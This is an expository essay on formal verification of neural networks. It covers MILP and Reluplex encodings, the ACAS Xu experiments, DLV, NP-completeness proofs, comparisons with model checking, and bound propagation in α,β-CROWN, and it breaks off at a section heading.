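Lomuscio and Maganti ask whether a set $O$ of outputs is reachable from a set $I$ of inputs, meaning that the network maps at least one input in $I$ to an output in $O$. To prove a property, one takes $O$ to be the outputs that violate it and shows that $O$ is unreachable from $I$. Each set must consist of the points that satisfy a finite list of linear constraints, such as "the angle is between −5 and −4 degrees" or "the first output is at least as large as the second".

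Everything in a ReLU network is linear except the ReLU itself, which consists of two linear pieces. Lomuscio and Maganti give each ReLU a binary variable $\delta$ that selects the piece. Let $z$ be the weighted sum that enters the unit, $y$ the unit's output, and $M$ a large constant. Four constraints then describe the unit:

| Constraint | If $\delta = 0$ | If $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $y \ge z$ | $y \ge z$ | $y \ge z$ |
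| $y \le z + M\delta$ | $y \le z$ | no effect |
| $y \ge 0$ | $y \ge 0$ | $y \ge 0$ |
| $y \le M(1-\delta)$ | no effect | $y \le 0$ |
| Together | $y = z$ and $z \ge 0$ | $y = 0$ and $z \le 0$ |

The constraints for all the units, together with those for $I$ and $O$, form a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Lomuscio and Maganti prove that this program has a solution exactly when $O$ is reachable from $I$. If an input in $I$ leads to $O$, running the network on it gives values for all the variables that satisfy the constraints. Conversely, any solution contains an input that leads to $O$, because the constraints force its values to match those the network would compute. A solver such as Gurobi, the commercial software they used, therefore returns either a counterexample or a proof that covers infinitely many inputs.

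If both inputs to the earlier unit, with weights 3 and −1 and bias −2, range from 1 to 2, then $z$ ranges from −1 to 3. The unit can output at least 2.5, because the inputs (2, 1) give 3 with $\delta = 0$. It cannot output 3.5 or more, because $\delta = 0$ would require $z \ge 3.5$, which is above the maximum of 3, and $\delta = 1$ would make the output 0.

$M$ must be chosen carefully. In the same unit, setting $M = 2$ would make the last constraint cap the output at 2 even when $\delta = 0$, so the solver would miss the output 2.5 and report a false proof. Lomuscio and Maganti require only that $M$ be "sufficiently large". But an enormous $M$ also causes problems, because solvers accept binary variables that are slightly off 0 or 1, and $M$ multiplies the error.

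Rounding can also lead to a false proof, because a tiny numerical error may make a program with a solution appear to have none. Lomuscio and Maganti therefore allow the constraints that link one layer to the next to miss by small amounts. The solver minimises the sum of these amounts, and a solution is accepted only if the sum is at most $10^{-6}$ (or $10^{-4}$ when the network's inputs are binary). It is doubtful whether this is always enough. Networks often run on 32-bit numbers, which are about $8 \times 10^{-6}$ apart near 100, the size of some of the margins Lomuscio and Maganti later check. A single rounding error can then exceed the $10^{-6}$ tolerance. Rounding might therefore break a property that only just holds, though not one that holds by a wide margin.

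### Balancing a pole

Lomuscio and Maganti's main example is a controller for a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. At each time step, the controller pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons to keep the pole up and the cart on the track. They trained a network with layers of 4, 16, 16, 16 and 2 units, 48 of them ReLUs. The inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two outputs are scores for pushing left and right, and the controller takes the action with the higher score.

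They checked four properties, each of which requires the score for pushing right to exceed the score for pushing left by a margin.

| Situation | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cart at rest in the centre, pole still and leaning 5° to the right | 100 | holds |
| Cart near the centre and almost at rest, pole leaning 4–5° to the right | 100 | holds |
| Cart near the left end, pole leaning 1.5–2° to the right | 10 | holds |
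| Cart near the left end, pole between 2° right and 1° left and not turning right | 10 | violated |

The first property fixes all four inputs, so a single run of the network would have been enough to check it. Each of the others covers infinitely many states. The solver found a counterexample to the last property in well under a second. In it, the cart is at −2.0, on a track that ends at −2.4, and is moving left at 0.4, while the pole leans 0.15° to the right and is turning left. Lomuscio and Maganti report that the network pushes left in this state, which they call a bug because both the cart's position and the pole's angle suggest a push to the right.

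Pushing left may not be an error here. The pole is almost upright and rotating left, and a cart keeps a pole up by moving in the direction the pole is falling. Even to bring the cart back from the left end of the track, a good controller may first push left so that the pole tips right and the cart can follow it. The property expresses someone's intuition about a single instant, and a query of this kind cannot establish whether the cart will leave the track a second later.

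To see how the method scales, Lomuscio and Maganti ran it on five more networks.

| Network | ReLUs | Slowest query (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 48 | 0.04 |
| Swinging pendulum | 96 | 0.65 |
| Car in a valley | 240 | 0.06 |
| Two-link pendulum (acrobot) | 232 | 47.28 |
| Topics of news articles | 512 | 40.30 |
| Handwritten digits, last layers only | 128 | 8.54 |

The figure for digits is uncertain because the paper's text gives "just over 2 secs" for the same query. The number of ReLUs predicts query time poorly. The acrobot network is slightly smaller than the car network, but its slowest query took almost 800 times as long. Lomuscio and Maganti attribute this to the larger state space the solver had to search.

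The two classifiers are weaker evidence than their size suggests. For the news network, the researchers fixed all but 50 of the 1,000 inputs. For the digit network, they left out the convolutional layers, which process the image first. In both cases, they had the solver look for an input that produces an output they already knew was reachable. The solver could stop as soon as it found one, whereas a proof has to rule out every case.

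### Breaking the ReLU rule and repairing it

Katz and colleagues at Stanford had published their method four months earlier. They too asked whether some input in one region leads to an output in another, but they wrote their own solver, Reluplex, which extends the simplex method.

Simplex finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep every variable between a lower and an upper bound. It starts with an assignment that may break some bounds and repairs one variable at a time, adjusting others as needed. It stops when every variable is within its bounds, or when one is not and no adjustment can help, which proves that there is no solution.

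Reluplex represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, one for its input and one for its output. During the search, the output may differ from the maximum of 0 and the input. The algorithm corrects this by changing one of the two values, much as it corrects a variable whose value is outside its bounds.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this on a network with one input $v$ and two hidden units, which receive $v$ and $-v$. The output is the sum of the two units, which by their printed equations is $\max(0, v) + \max(0, -v) = |v|$. They write that the output always equals the input, but this is true only when $v$ is not negative. The error does not affect the example, because the query is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

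| Repair | Input | Unit 1 (before, after) | Unit 2 (before, after) | Output | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | output below 0.5 |
| Raise the output | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | output is not the sum of the units |
| Raise unit 1 after its ReLU | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | unit 1 breaks the ReLU rule |
| Raise unit 1 before its ReLU | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | unit 1 does not match the input |
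| Raise the input | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | unit 2 does not match the input |
| Lower unit 2 before its ReLU | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The search ends with the input 0.5, and the algorithm never had to ask which of the two pieces a ReLU was on. (It treats the mismatch in an equation as one more variable, whose bounds are both zero.)

Repairs can also repeat without reaching a solution. After Reluplex has repaired the same pair five times, it splits the problem into a case where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive, and solves each. A method that split on every ReLU would face $2^n$ cases for $n$ units, or about $10^{90}$ for a network with 300. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so some queries will probably always be slow. In practice, two techniques reduce the number of splits. First, the solver uses the equations to tighten the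 bounds on each variable, and it doesn't need to split a ReLU if the bounds show that its input cannot change sign. Often, after splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. Second, when a case leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which earlier split caused it and can undo several splits at once.

The Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete, but its implementation may not be, because it uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Every 5,000 steps, the program measures the accumulated rounding error and rebuilds its equations from the original ones if the error exceeds $10^{-6}$. Katz and colleagues state that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

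### Advice for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers had computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks could replace the table and needed less than 3 megabytes. Testers had run earlier versions through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks.

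Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Its outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (no need to turn), and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Which network is used depends on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine.

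Katz and colleagues first compared their solver, Reluplex, with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries. Each query tested whether one output could reach a certain value, and in all eight it could. With a limit of four hours per query, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi solved three in about a second each, but according to its logs, it ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each.

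They then checked ten properties that matter for the system itself. The times are totals over all networks for which the solver reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
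| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
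| 9. Intruder near, last advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, last advice "strong left": "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

For property 8, the solver found an input on which the network departs from the table it is meant to replace. Simulations had also exposed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, however, Katz and colleagues decided that the networks were right and the property was wrong. The system has a strong bias towards repeating its last advice, so after advising a turn it may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away.

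The short descriptions also make the proofs sound broader than they are. Property 3 covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.5 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft at high speed. Property 7 allows any angle, any heading and any distance up to 60,760 feet, but the solver reached no answer on it. Each property concerns a single piece of advice, so none of them implies that two aircraft will not collide.

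Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the networks, at five inputs and with five sizes of permitted change. At three of the inputs, no change of up to 0.1 in any input value, the largest size they tried, altered the advice. At another, the solver found a change of at most 0.05 that did. Time again rose steeply with the size of the region: for one input, the proof took 6 seconds for changes up to 0.01 and 4 hours for changes up to 0.1. They also describe a global version, in which two copies of the network receive any two nearby inputs and must give similar outputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and they managed it only on small networks.

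### A search through the layers

Huang and colleagues, at Oxford, had gone after much larger networks in October 2016, but with a narrower question. Their tool, DLV, checks only local robustness around a chosen image. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and select the units whose values for this image lie furthest from the layer's average. The region to search consists of all points where these values move by no more than a set amount.
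2. Choose a set of "manipulations", which are steps of fixed size up or down in some of the values.
3. Apply the steps one after another in every possible combination until they leave the region, and compute the network's classification at each point. If the class changes, work backwards to an image that produces those values.
4. If the class never changes, move to the next layer, choose a region there that covers the previous one, and repeat with finer steps until the output layer.

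Because the tool examines finitely many points, it could miss a misclassification between two of them. Huang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the steps are minimal, meaning that any change of class along a step is visible at one of its ends. They call minimal steps impractical to compute and instead use smaller and smaller steps, which for images need not go below one unit of pixel brightness. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), later work showed how to guarantee minimality using a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

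In their smallest experiment, a network with two inputs had learned to tell points above a curve from points below it. The tool checked the nine points of a coarse grid around one input, found no change of class and declared the network safe at the input layer, although the region contained points of the other class. It found one of these only when it took finer steps in the first hidden layer.

On larger networks the tool takes more shortcuts. It varies only some of the units in a layer, treats the features of an image one by one as if they were independent, and lets the steps in one layer match those in the previous layer only approximately. On a network for handwritten digits with about 600,000 parameters, it found misclassifications for most images by changing fewer than 100 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. With at most 40 changes, it reported some images as safe through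 every layer. On VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, it found a change that made the network classify one street sign as a "bird house". It reported another sign as safe for changes to 20,000 values, about 0.6% of those in the first hidden layer.

According to the abstract, DLV will find any adversarial example in the given region, but this holds only with minimal steps and a full search. Its use on VGG16 was closer to a systematic attack than to verification. DLV was competent as an attack but not the best. On 500 digits, DLV and an existing method called JSMA each fooled the network almost every time, but DLV's changes were on average about two and a half times as large.

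### What each group made of the others

Katz and colleagues objected that a "safe" result from Huang and colleagues' method depends on the assumption that a finite set of points represents an infinite region, whereas Reluplex leaves no gaps between points. Huang and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that Reluplex handles more general properties but works only for ReLUs and encodes the whole network at once. They doubted that it would scale from 300 ReLUs to their digit network, which by their count has 630,016. Lomuscio and Maganti acknowledged that Huang and colleagues' method works for any activation function, but did not see how to extend it from adversarial examples to reachability in general.

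Katz and colleagues had in effect already tested Lomuscio and Maganti's idea when they gave their queries to Gurobi. Their encoding uses two binary variables per ReLU instead of one, but the two must add up to 1, so only one is free and the programs are nearly the same. Lomuscio and Maganti's encoding has one advantage, which is that the constraint $y \ge z$ applies whether a unit is active or inactive. Katz and colleagues switch it off for inactive units, which leaves the solver with weaker constraints before it splits into cases.

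Lomuscio and Maganti acknowledged that Reluplex had much the same aims and that its developers had worked independently. They argued that it lacked a formal correspondence between reachability and linear programs, and that Katz and colleagues had not tried to optimise the linear programs in their comparison. They also judged their own encoding much more efficient because it handled more than 500 ReLUs "with ease", while the Reluplex study stopped at 300.

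That comparison is weak because the 500 ReLUs sat in a single layer of the news network, with most inputs fixed and an answer already known to exist. The 300 were spread over six layers, and most of the results on them were proofs. Lomuscio and Maganti wrote that a proper comparison would have to wait until Katz and colleagues released all their data. They cited the February 2017 version, and the extended version of the conference paper from the same year gives an online address for the code and experiments. By their own account, their method covers the kind of query that Katz and colleagues had posed about ACAS Xu, so they could have run such queries if they had had those networks. Their section on experiments instead explains the missing comparison by saying that no other approach to reachability existed, which contradicts what they had written about Reluplex a few pages earlier.

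## Why had neural networks fallen behind?

A rough count suggests there was a gap. Mikulski and colleagues cite eleven works on algorithms and tools for model checking the logics of agents, nine of them published by the end of 2017. In June 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot named three verification systems for neural networks. Neither group aimed for a complete list, so the counts are only weak evidence. But even in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), Urban and Miné called formal-methods research on machine learning "extremely limited" compared with what the aircraft industry already used. One of that industry's tools, Astrée, checks programs of a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms.

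The obvious explanation is that networks are mathematically harder to verify.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

Katz and colleagues stated that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a given kind of output is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of any "yes" answer, meaning in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

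The statement is true, but both halves of the original proof have gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

The first half of the proof must show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues use the input as the certificate, since anyone can run the network on it and check the output. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they do not show that any suitable input has a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange's certificate instead records whether each ReLU is active or inactive. With those states fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists.

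Verifying a network with ten ReLUs therefore takes at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ linear programs, however many inputs the network has. Having many inputs makes the problem hard only if the network also has many ReLUs. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) instead attributes the NP-hardness to the high dimensionality of the data.

The second half must show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle already known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. Take this formula:

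$$(p \lor q \lor r) \land (\neg p \lor q \lor s) \land (\neg q \lor r \lor s)$$

Each variable becomes an input to a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network then do the logic:

- Negation is $1 - x$.
- A clause is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$, which gives 0 if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- The output adds up the clauses, so it is 3 when all three hold.

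If $p$ and $q$ are true and the others false, the first two clauses give 1, the third gives 0, and the output is 2. Making $s$ true as well raises the output to 3. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output can be 3 could therefore quickly decide whether all three clauses can be true at once, and the same construction works for any 3-SAT formula.

Inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, each clause gives 1, and every formula looks satisfiable. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues choose a very small $\varepsilon$, compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 + \varepsilon)$ for each input $x$, and require the result to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Sälzer and Lange point out that every value from 0 to 1 passes this test, not only values close to 0 or 1 as Katz and colleagues claim. At ½,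 both terms are 0. The construction as printed would therefore classify every formula as satisfiable.

The repair is to require that $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$ equal 0. The two ReLUs add up to the distance between $x$ and ½, which is ½ only when $x$ is 0 or 1.

The problem stays NP-hard even for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one negative number and one positive number).

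### Harder problems already had tools

NP-completeness alone cannot explain the lag, because people had been building model checkers for problems at least as hard. In order of increasing difficulty, the main complexity classes are polynomial time, NP, PSPACE (the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory), exponential time and doubly exponential time. Undecidable problems lie outside all of these classes, because no algorithm can solve them in every case.

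The table uses three logics. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs of a system. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses strategic properties in formulas such as $\langle\langle \mathit{controller} \rangle\rangle\,\mathsf{G}\,p$, and ATL\* allows richer statements about time inside such formulas.

| Question | Input that describes the system | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can a ReLU network produce a given output? | its weights | NP-complete |
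| Do all runs satisfy an LTL formula? | a list of all states and steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Does an ATL formula hold? Agents see everything | a list of all states and steps | polynomial time |
| The same | a compact program | complete for exponential time |
| Does an ATL\* formula hold? Agents see everything | a list of all states and steps | complete for doubly exponential time |
| Does an ATL formula hold? Agents see only part and have no memory | a list of all states and steps | polynomial time, if an NP solver is on call |
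| The same | Boolean formulas | polynomial time, if a solver for the exponential-time version of NP is on call |
| Does an ATL formula hold? Agents see only part and remember everything | a list of all states and steps | undecidable |

The LTL result dates from 1985, according to *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016). *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) gives the ATL\* result. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives all the ATL results except the last.

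These results measure their inputs differently, so comparing them without the middle column is misleading. LTL model checking is hard in theory because of the formula. A 1985 algorithm takes time exponential in the length of the formula but only linear in the size of the model. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) explains that formulas are usually short. In practice, the obstacle is the size of the model, because of state explosion.

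A network verifier receives a table of weights, which is a compact description of a network that might have $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs if it has 300 of them. It should be compared with a model checker that receives a page of rules for twenty trains rather than a list of their 7 billion states. The older problems are harder when the input is compact. Even plain reachability (can two trains be in the tunnel at once?) is PSPACE-complete, which is a textbook result, and model checking ATL takes exponential rather than polynomial time. Lomuscio had made this point about ATL years earlier, with van der Hoek and Wooldridge. He and colleagues return to it because tools like MCMAS read compact descriptions, and they also correct a published result for agents with partial information.

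Verification can also be hard when the states are listed explicitly. In *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008) show that model checking ATL is no longer known to be polynomial if the number of agents can vary. Ten agents with three actions each, for example, have 59,049 joint actions in every state.

In *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, Dima and Ţiplea (2011) convert an arbitrary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a finite game for three agents. The first two agents can avoid an error state forever exactly when the machine never halts. An agent must act the same way after any two histories it cannot tell apart, and the construction uses this rule to carry information from one cell of the machine's tape to the next. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary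 Turing machine halts, so none can decide, for every such game, whether the two agents can avoid the error state.

Other researchers had announced this result years before anyone published a proof, and they built tools anyway by restricting the problem. MCMAS considers only strategies without memory. In *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) allowed strategies with memory but restricted the agents' information. They proved the problem decidable for some classes of system, such as those with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each one observes at least as much as the next.

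Neural network researchers could make a similar trade-off. Bastani and colleagues searched only a region around one input where no ReLU switches between active and inactive, which reduces the problem to a single linear program.

Complexity classes also describe only the worst inputs of each size, so a tool can succeed if the queries people care about are much easier. Neural network queries often were not. Katz and colleagues report that solvers that split on every ReLU ran into the exponential worst case in practice. The railway and voter examples avoided their worst cases because of how people had designed those systems.

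### Parts that a designer put there

In Mikulski and colleagues' voting model, the coercer is a separate module with a few variables, and each voter's module reads only the coercer's decision. The researchers could therefore replace him with a simplified coercer who waits for the first voter's report, regardless of how he treats the other voters. This cut the number of states a hundredfold with five voters. The experiment is close to a controlled test of how much modules help, because the property and the search algorithms stayed the same.

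A trained network has no recognizable part, such as a coercer, that a person could simplify. Each hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 units, and each unit after the first hidden layer takes all 50 outputs of the previous layer as input. No unit is labelled "intruder" or "turn". Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, describes a network as a tangle of if-then-else statements that a person would be unlikely to write. Mohseni and colleagues add that under safety standards, reviewers are expected to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, which they cannot do with a network. Mohseni and colleagues also cite a review of automotive standards which found that about 40% of software safety methods did not apply to machine-learning models.

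Symmetry does not help much with neural networks either. Swapping two identical trains does not affect the railway, so a checker can treat "train 1 inside, train 2 waiting" and "train 2 inside, train 1 waiting" as one case. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, does not affect what the network computes, but this relates two different sets of weights and does not make any two cases within a single network equivalent.

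Networks do have some regularities, though. Pulina and Tacchella's boxes are an abstraction that needs no designed parts, only a limit on the slope of the activation function. But according to Urban and Miné, ten times the precision made the encoding a hundred times larger. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often fixed all the others as active or inactive. This regularity comes from the network's numerical values rather than from a designer, and exploiting it required a solver that tracked the bounds on each ReLU.

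### Solvers without ReLUs

General-purpose solvers could express a ReLU only as a choice between two cases. When Katz and colleagues tried five of them on ACAS Xu, none answered more than three of the eight queries that Reluplex answered. They blame the SMT solvers' poor results on the lack of direct support for ReLUs and on exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. Their experiment does not separate the two causes. Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic and still timed out whenever it had to split cases, which suggests that fast arithmetic alone was not enough.

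But this doesn't fully answer the question, since someone could have built such a solver earlier. Dantzig's book on linear programming, which Katz and colleagues cite for the simplex method, dates from 1963. Solvers for propositional logic were using conflict analysis (working out which earlier choice caused a contradiction) by 1999, and a technique that lets a specialised solver request case splits appeared in 2006.

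There was little demand for ReLUs in 2006. The papers that Goodfellow and Papernot cite for networks of this kind date from 2009 to 2011. Earlier networks mostly used smooth functions such as the logistic function, which cannot be split into a finite number of linear cases. The lack of an engine hindered anyone who tried to verify a network in 2015, but it looks more like a result of the field's youth than a separate cause of the lag.

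### A later start

| Year | Programs, reactive systems and multi-agent systems | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | Floyd, Hoare and Naur develop logics for proving programs correct | |
| 1981 | Two pairs of researchers independently publish model checking | |
| 1997–1998 | ATL, then Mocha, a model checker for systems made of modules | |
| 2003 | First release of MCMAS | Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria |
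| 2010 | | Pulina and Tacchella verify a network with three hidden units |
| 2012 | | Deep networks spread in speech recognition and image classification |
| 2013 | | Szegedy and colleagues report adversarial examples |
| 2016–2017 | | DLV, Reluplex, and Lomuscio and Maganti's method |

The researchers who worked on neural networks were quick if we count from when people had a pressing reason to worry. DLV came four years after the success of deep networks in 2012 and three years after the discovery of adversarial examples, whereas Mocha came seventeen years after the invention of model checking.

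Another fair approach is to compare the two fields at the same age. In 2017, model checking was 36 years old, and the verification of neural networks was seven. When model checking was seven, in 1988, its tools still listed states one by one, which according to Urban and Miné severely limited the size of the models they could check. Symbolic methods arrived around 1990.

The later start probably explains most of the difference in the number and maturity of tools. It explains the slow progress after 2010 less well. Networks had been around for decades by then, Kurd and Kelly had asked for analytical methods in 2003, and Pulina and Tacchella had shown that one was possible. Yet little followed until the eight months or so from October 2016, when three groups published methods.

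Verification of neural networks plausibly fell behind because there was little demand for it. According to Kurd and Kelly, neural networks in safety-critical settings mostly gave advice in 2003. By 2017, Katz and colleagues could cite projects that used them to control cars and avoid aircraft collisions.

### Accuracy as evidence

Most people who built neural networks were not looking for proofs. According to Wing, the machine-learning community treats accuracy as its gold standard. Mohseni and colleagues note that test-set scores have let researchers in many fields track their progress. Learning theory's guarantees had less influence because, according to Goodfellow and Papernot, they are often so conservative that engineers do not use them.

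The custom made sense for a program that sorts holiday photographs, where one mistake in a thousand is only a nuisance. Wing observes that traditional verification proves a statement about all inputs or all runs, while developers intend a learned model to work only on the kinds of data found in the real world. A claim about every possible input may be more than they want, and for many tasks nobody could have stated the property to prove.

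It is hard to say whether reliance on test sets was a cause or a result of the lag in verification. Mohseni and colleagues argue that developers fell back on test sets because they had no verification techniques, which would make that reliance a result. Researchers in formal methods had never accepted tests as proof, but they mostly did not work on neural networks either, so the habits of machine learning cannot fully explain the lag.

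Another reason, according to Goodfellow and Papernot, is that networks in 2017 were so easy to break that testing them on unusual inputs was enough to expose their flaws. A verifier cannot prove that a network is robust when it isn't. If most image classifiers are not robust, a verifier checking them for robustness will usually find a counterexample, and an attack may find one faster. DLV's results on handwritten digits fit this pattern, whereas the ACAS Xu network that Katz and colleagues tested was robust at most of the inputs they chose. Verification was therefore more useful to developers of small controllers than to developers of image classifiers, at least until someone learned to train robust classifiers.

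### Were the two sides verifying the same kind of thing?

The comparison is arguably unfair, because the trains, voters, muddy children and prisoners are all models that people wrote by hand. Urban and Miné stress that a model checker's guarantees hold for the model and not for the original system, and that it is difficult to write a model that is both faithful and easy to check. Reluplex analysed the trained weights themselves, so apart from rounding errors, its proofs applied to the network that would run. Under the standard applied to multi-agent systems, an engineer could have verified a hand-drawn state machine with a dozen states as a model of a neural controller.

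The objection holds for much of the multi-agent work, and it makes 300 ReLUs look more impressive next to $10^{12}$ states, but it does not hold for the older methods in general. Fisher and Dennis checked the program that their aircraft agent runs. Microsoft has checked Windows device drivers with model checkers that automatically extract an abstract model from source code. Urban and Miné describe a tool chain from the aircraft industry in which Astrée checks the source code and CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, ensures that the compiled program behaves the same way.

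Hand-made models can also expose a flaw in a protocol before anyone builds it. A neural network cannot be checked this early, because training has to produce the rule first. Reluplex worked on real weights, but they came from a prototype, and Reluplex's proofs did not cover the software that would evaluate the network or the flight of the aircraft.

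## How does a neural-network verifier work today?

Reluplex and the encoding by Lomuscio and Maganti both describe every ReLU exactly and use a solver to work through the cases. Most leading verifiers now start with a rough, quickly computed bound on the network's output, and split the problem into cases only where the bound is too loose to show whether the property holds. α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, is a prominent example.

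A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the method:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

The property to prove is that $f(x)$ never exceeds 0.1. This holds because $f$ is 0 up to $x = -0.5$, falls to −0.5 at $x = 0$ and stays there. Nobody can plot a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to prove such properties from bounds.

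### Intervals and straight lines

The simplest bound comes from interval arithmetic, also called interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)$ lies between 0 and 1.5, so the difference is at most $1 - 0 = 1$. This bound is correct but far above 0.1, because it combines $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 1$, which requires $x = 1$, with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5) = 0$, which requires $x \le -0.5$. In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer.

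A linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on $x$. Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the unit simply outputs $z$, and if $u \le 0$, it outputs 0. Only an unstable unit, with $l < 0 < u$, needs an approximation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the form that α,β-CROWN uses:

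$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

For an upper bound on $f$, the verifier needs the upper line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the lower line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)$, since the latter enters with a minus sign. With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the upper line is $(x+1)/2$. Choosing $\alpha = \tfrac12$ for the other unit gives

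$$f(x) \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{x + 0.5}{2} = 0.25.$$

The two terms in $x$ cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The bound is four times better, though still too loose to prove the property.

In a larger network, the verifier does the same calculation backwards from the output. It starts by writing the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. It then replaces each unit whose weight is positive with that unit's upper line, and each unit whose weight is negative with its lower line, which leaves a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier. It repeats this until it has a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box of inputs lies at a corner. According to Li and colleagues, the whole pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

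The lines require $l$ and $u$ for every hidden unit. Interval arithmetic can compute these with little computation, but running the backward pass once for each unit gives tighter values.

The method also works for other operations that have linear lower and upper bounds. For example, for a product $xy$ with $x \ge l_x$ and $y \ge l_y$, the expression $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives the linear lower bound $xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y$. The current tool has such bounds for sines, square roots, softmax and many other functions, so it can bound a formula that combines a network with the equations of a physical system.

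### Choosing the slope

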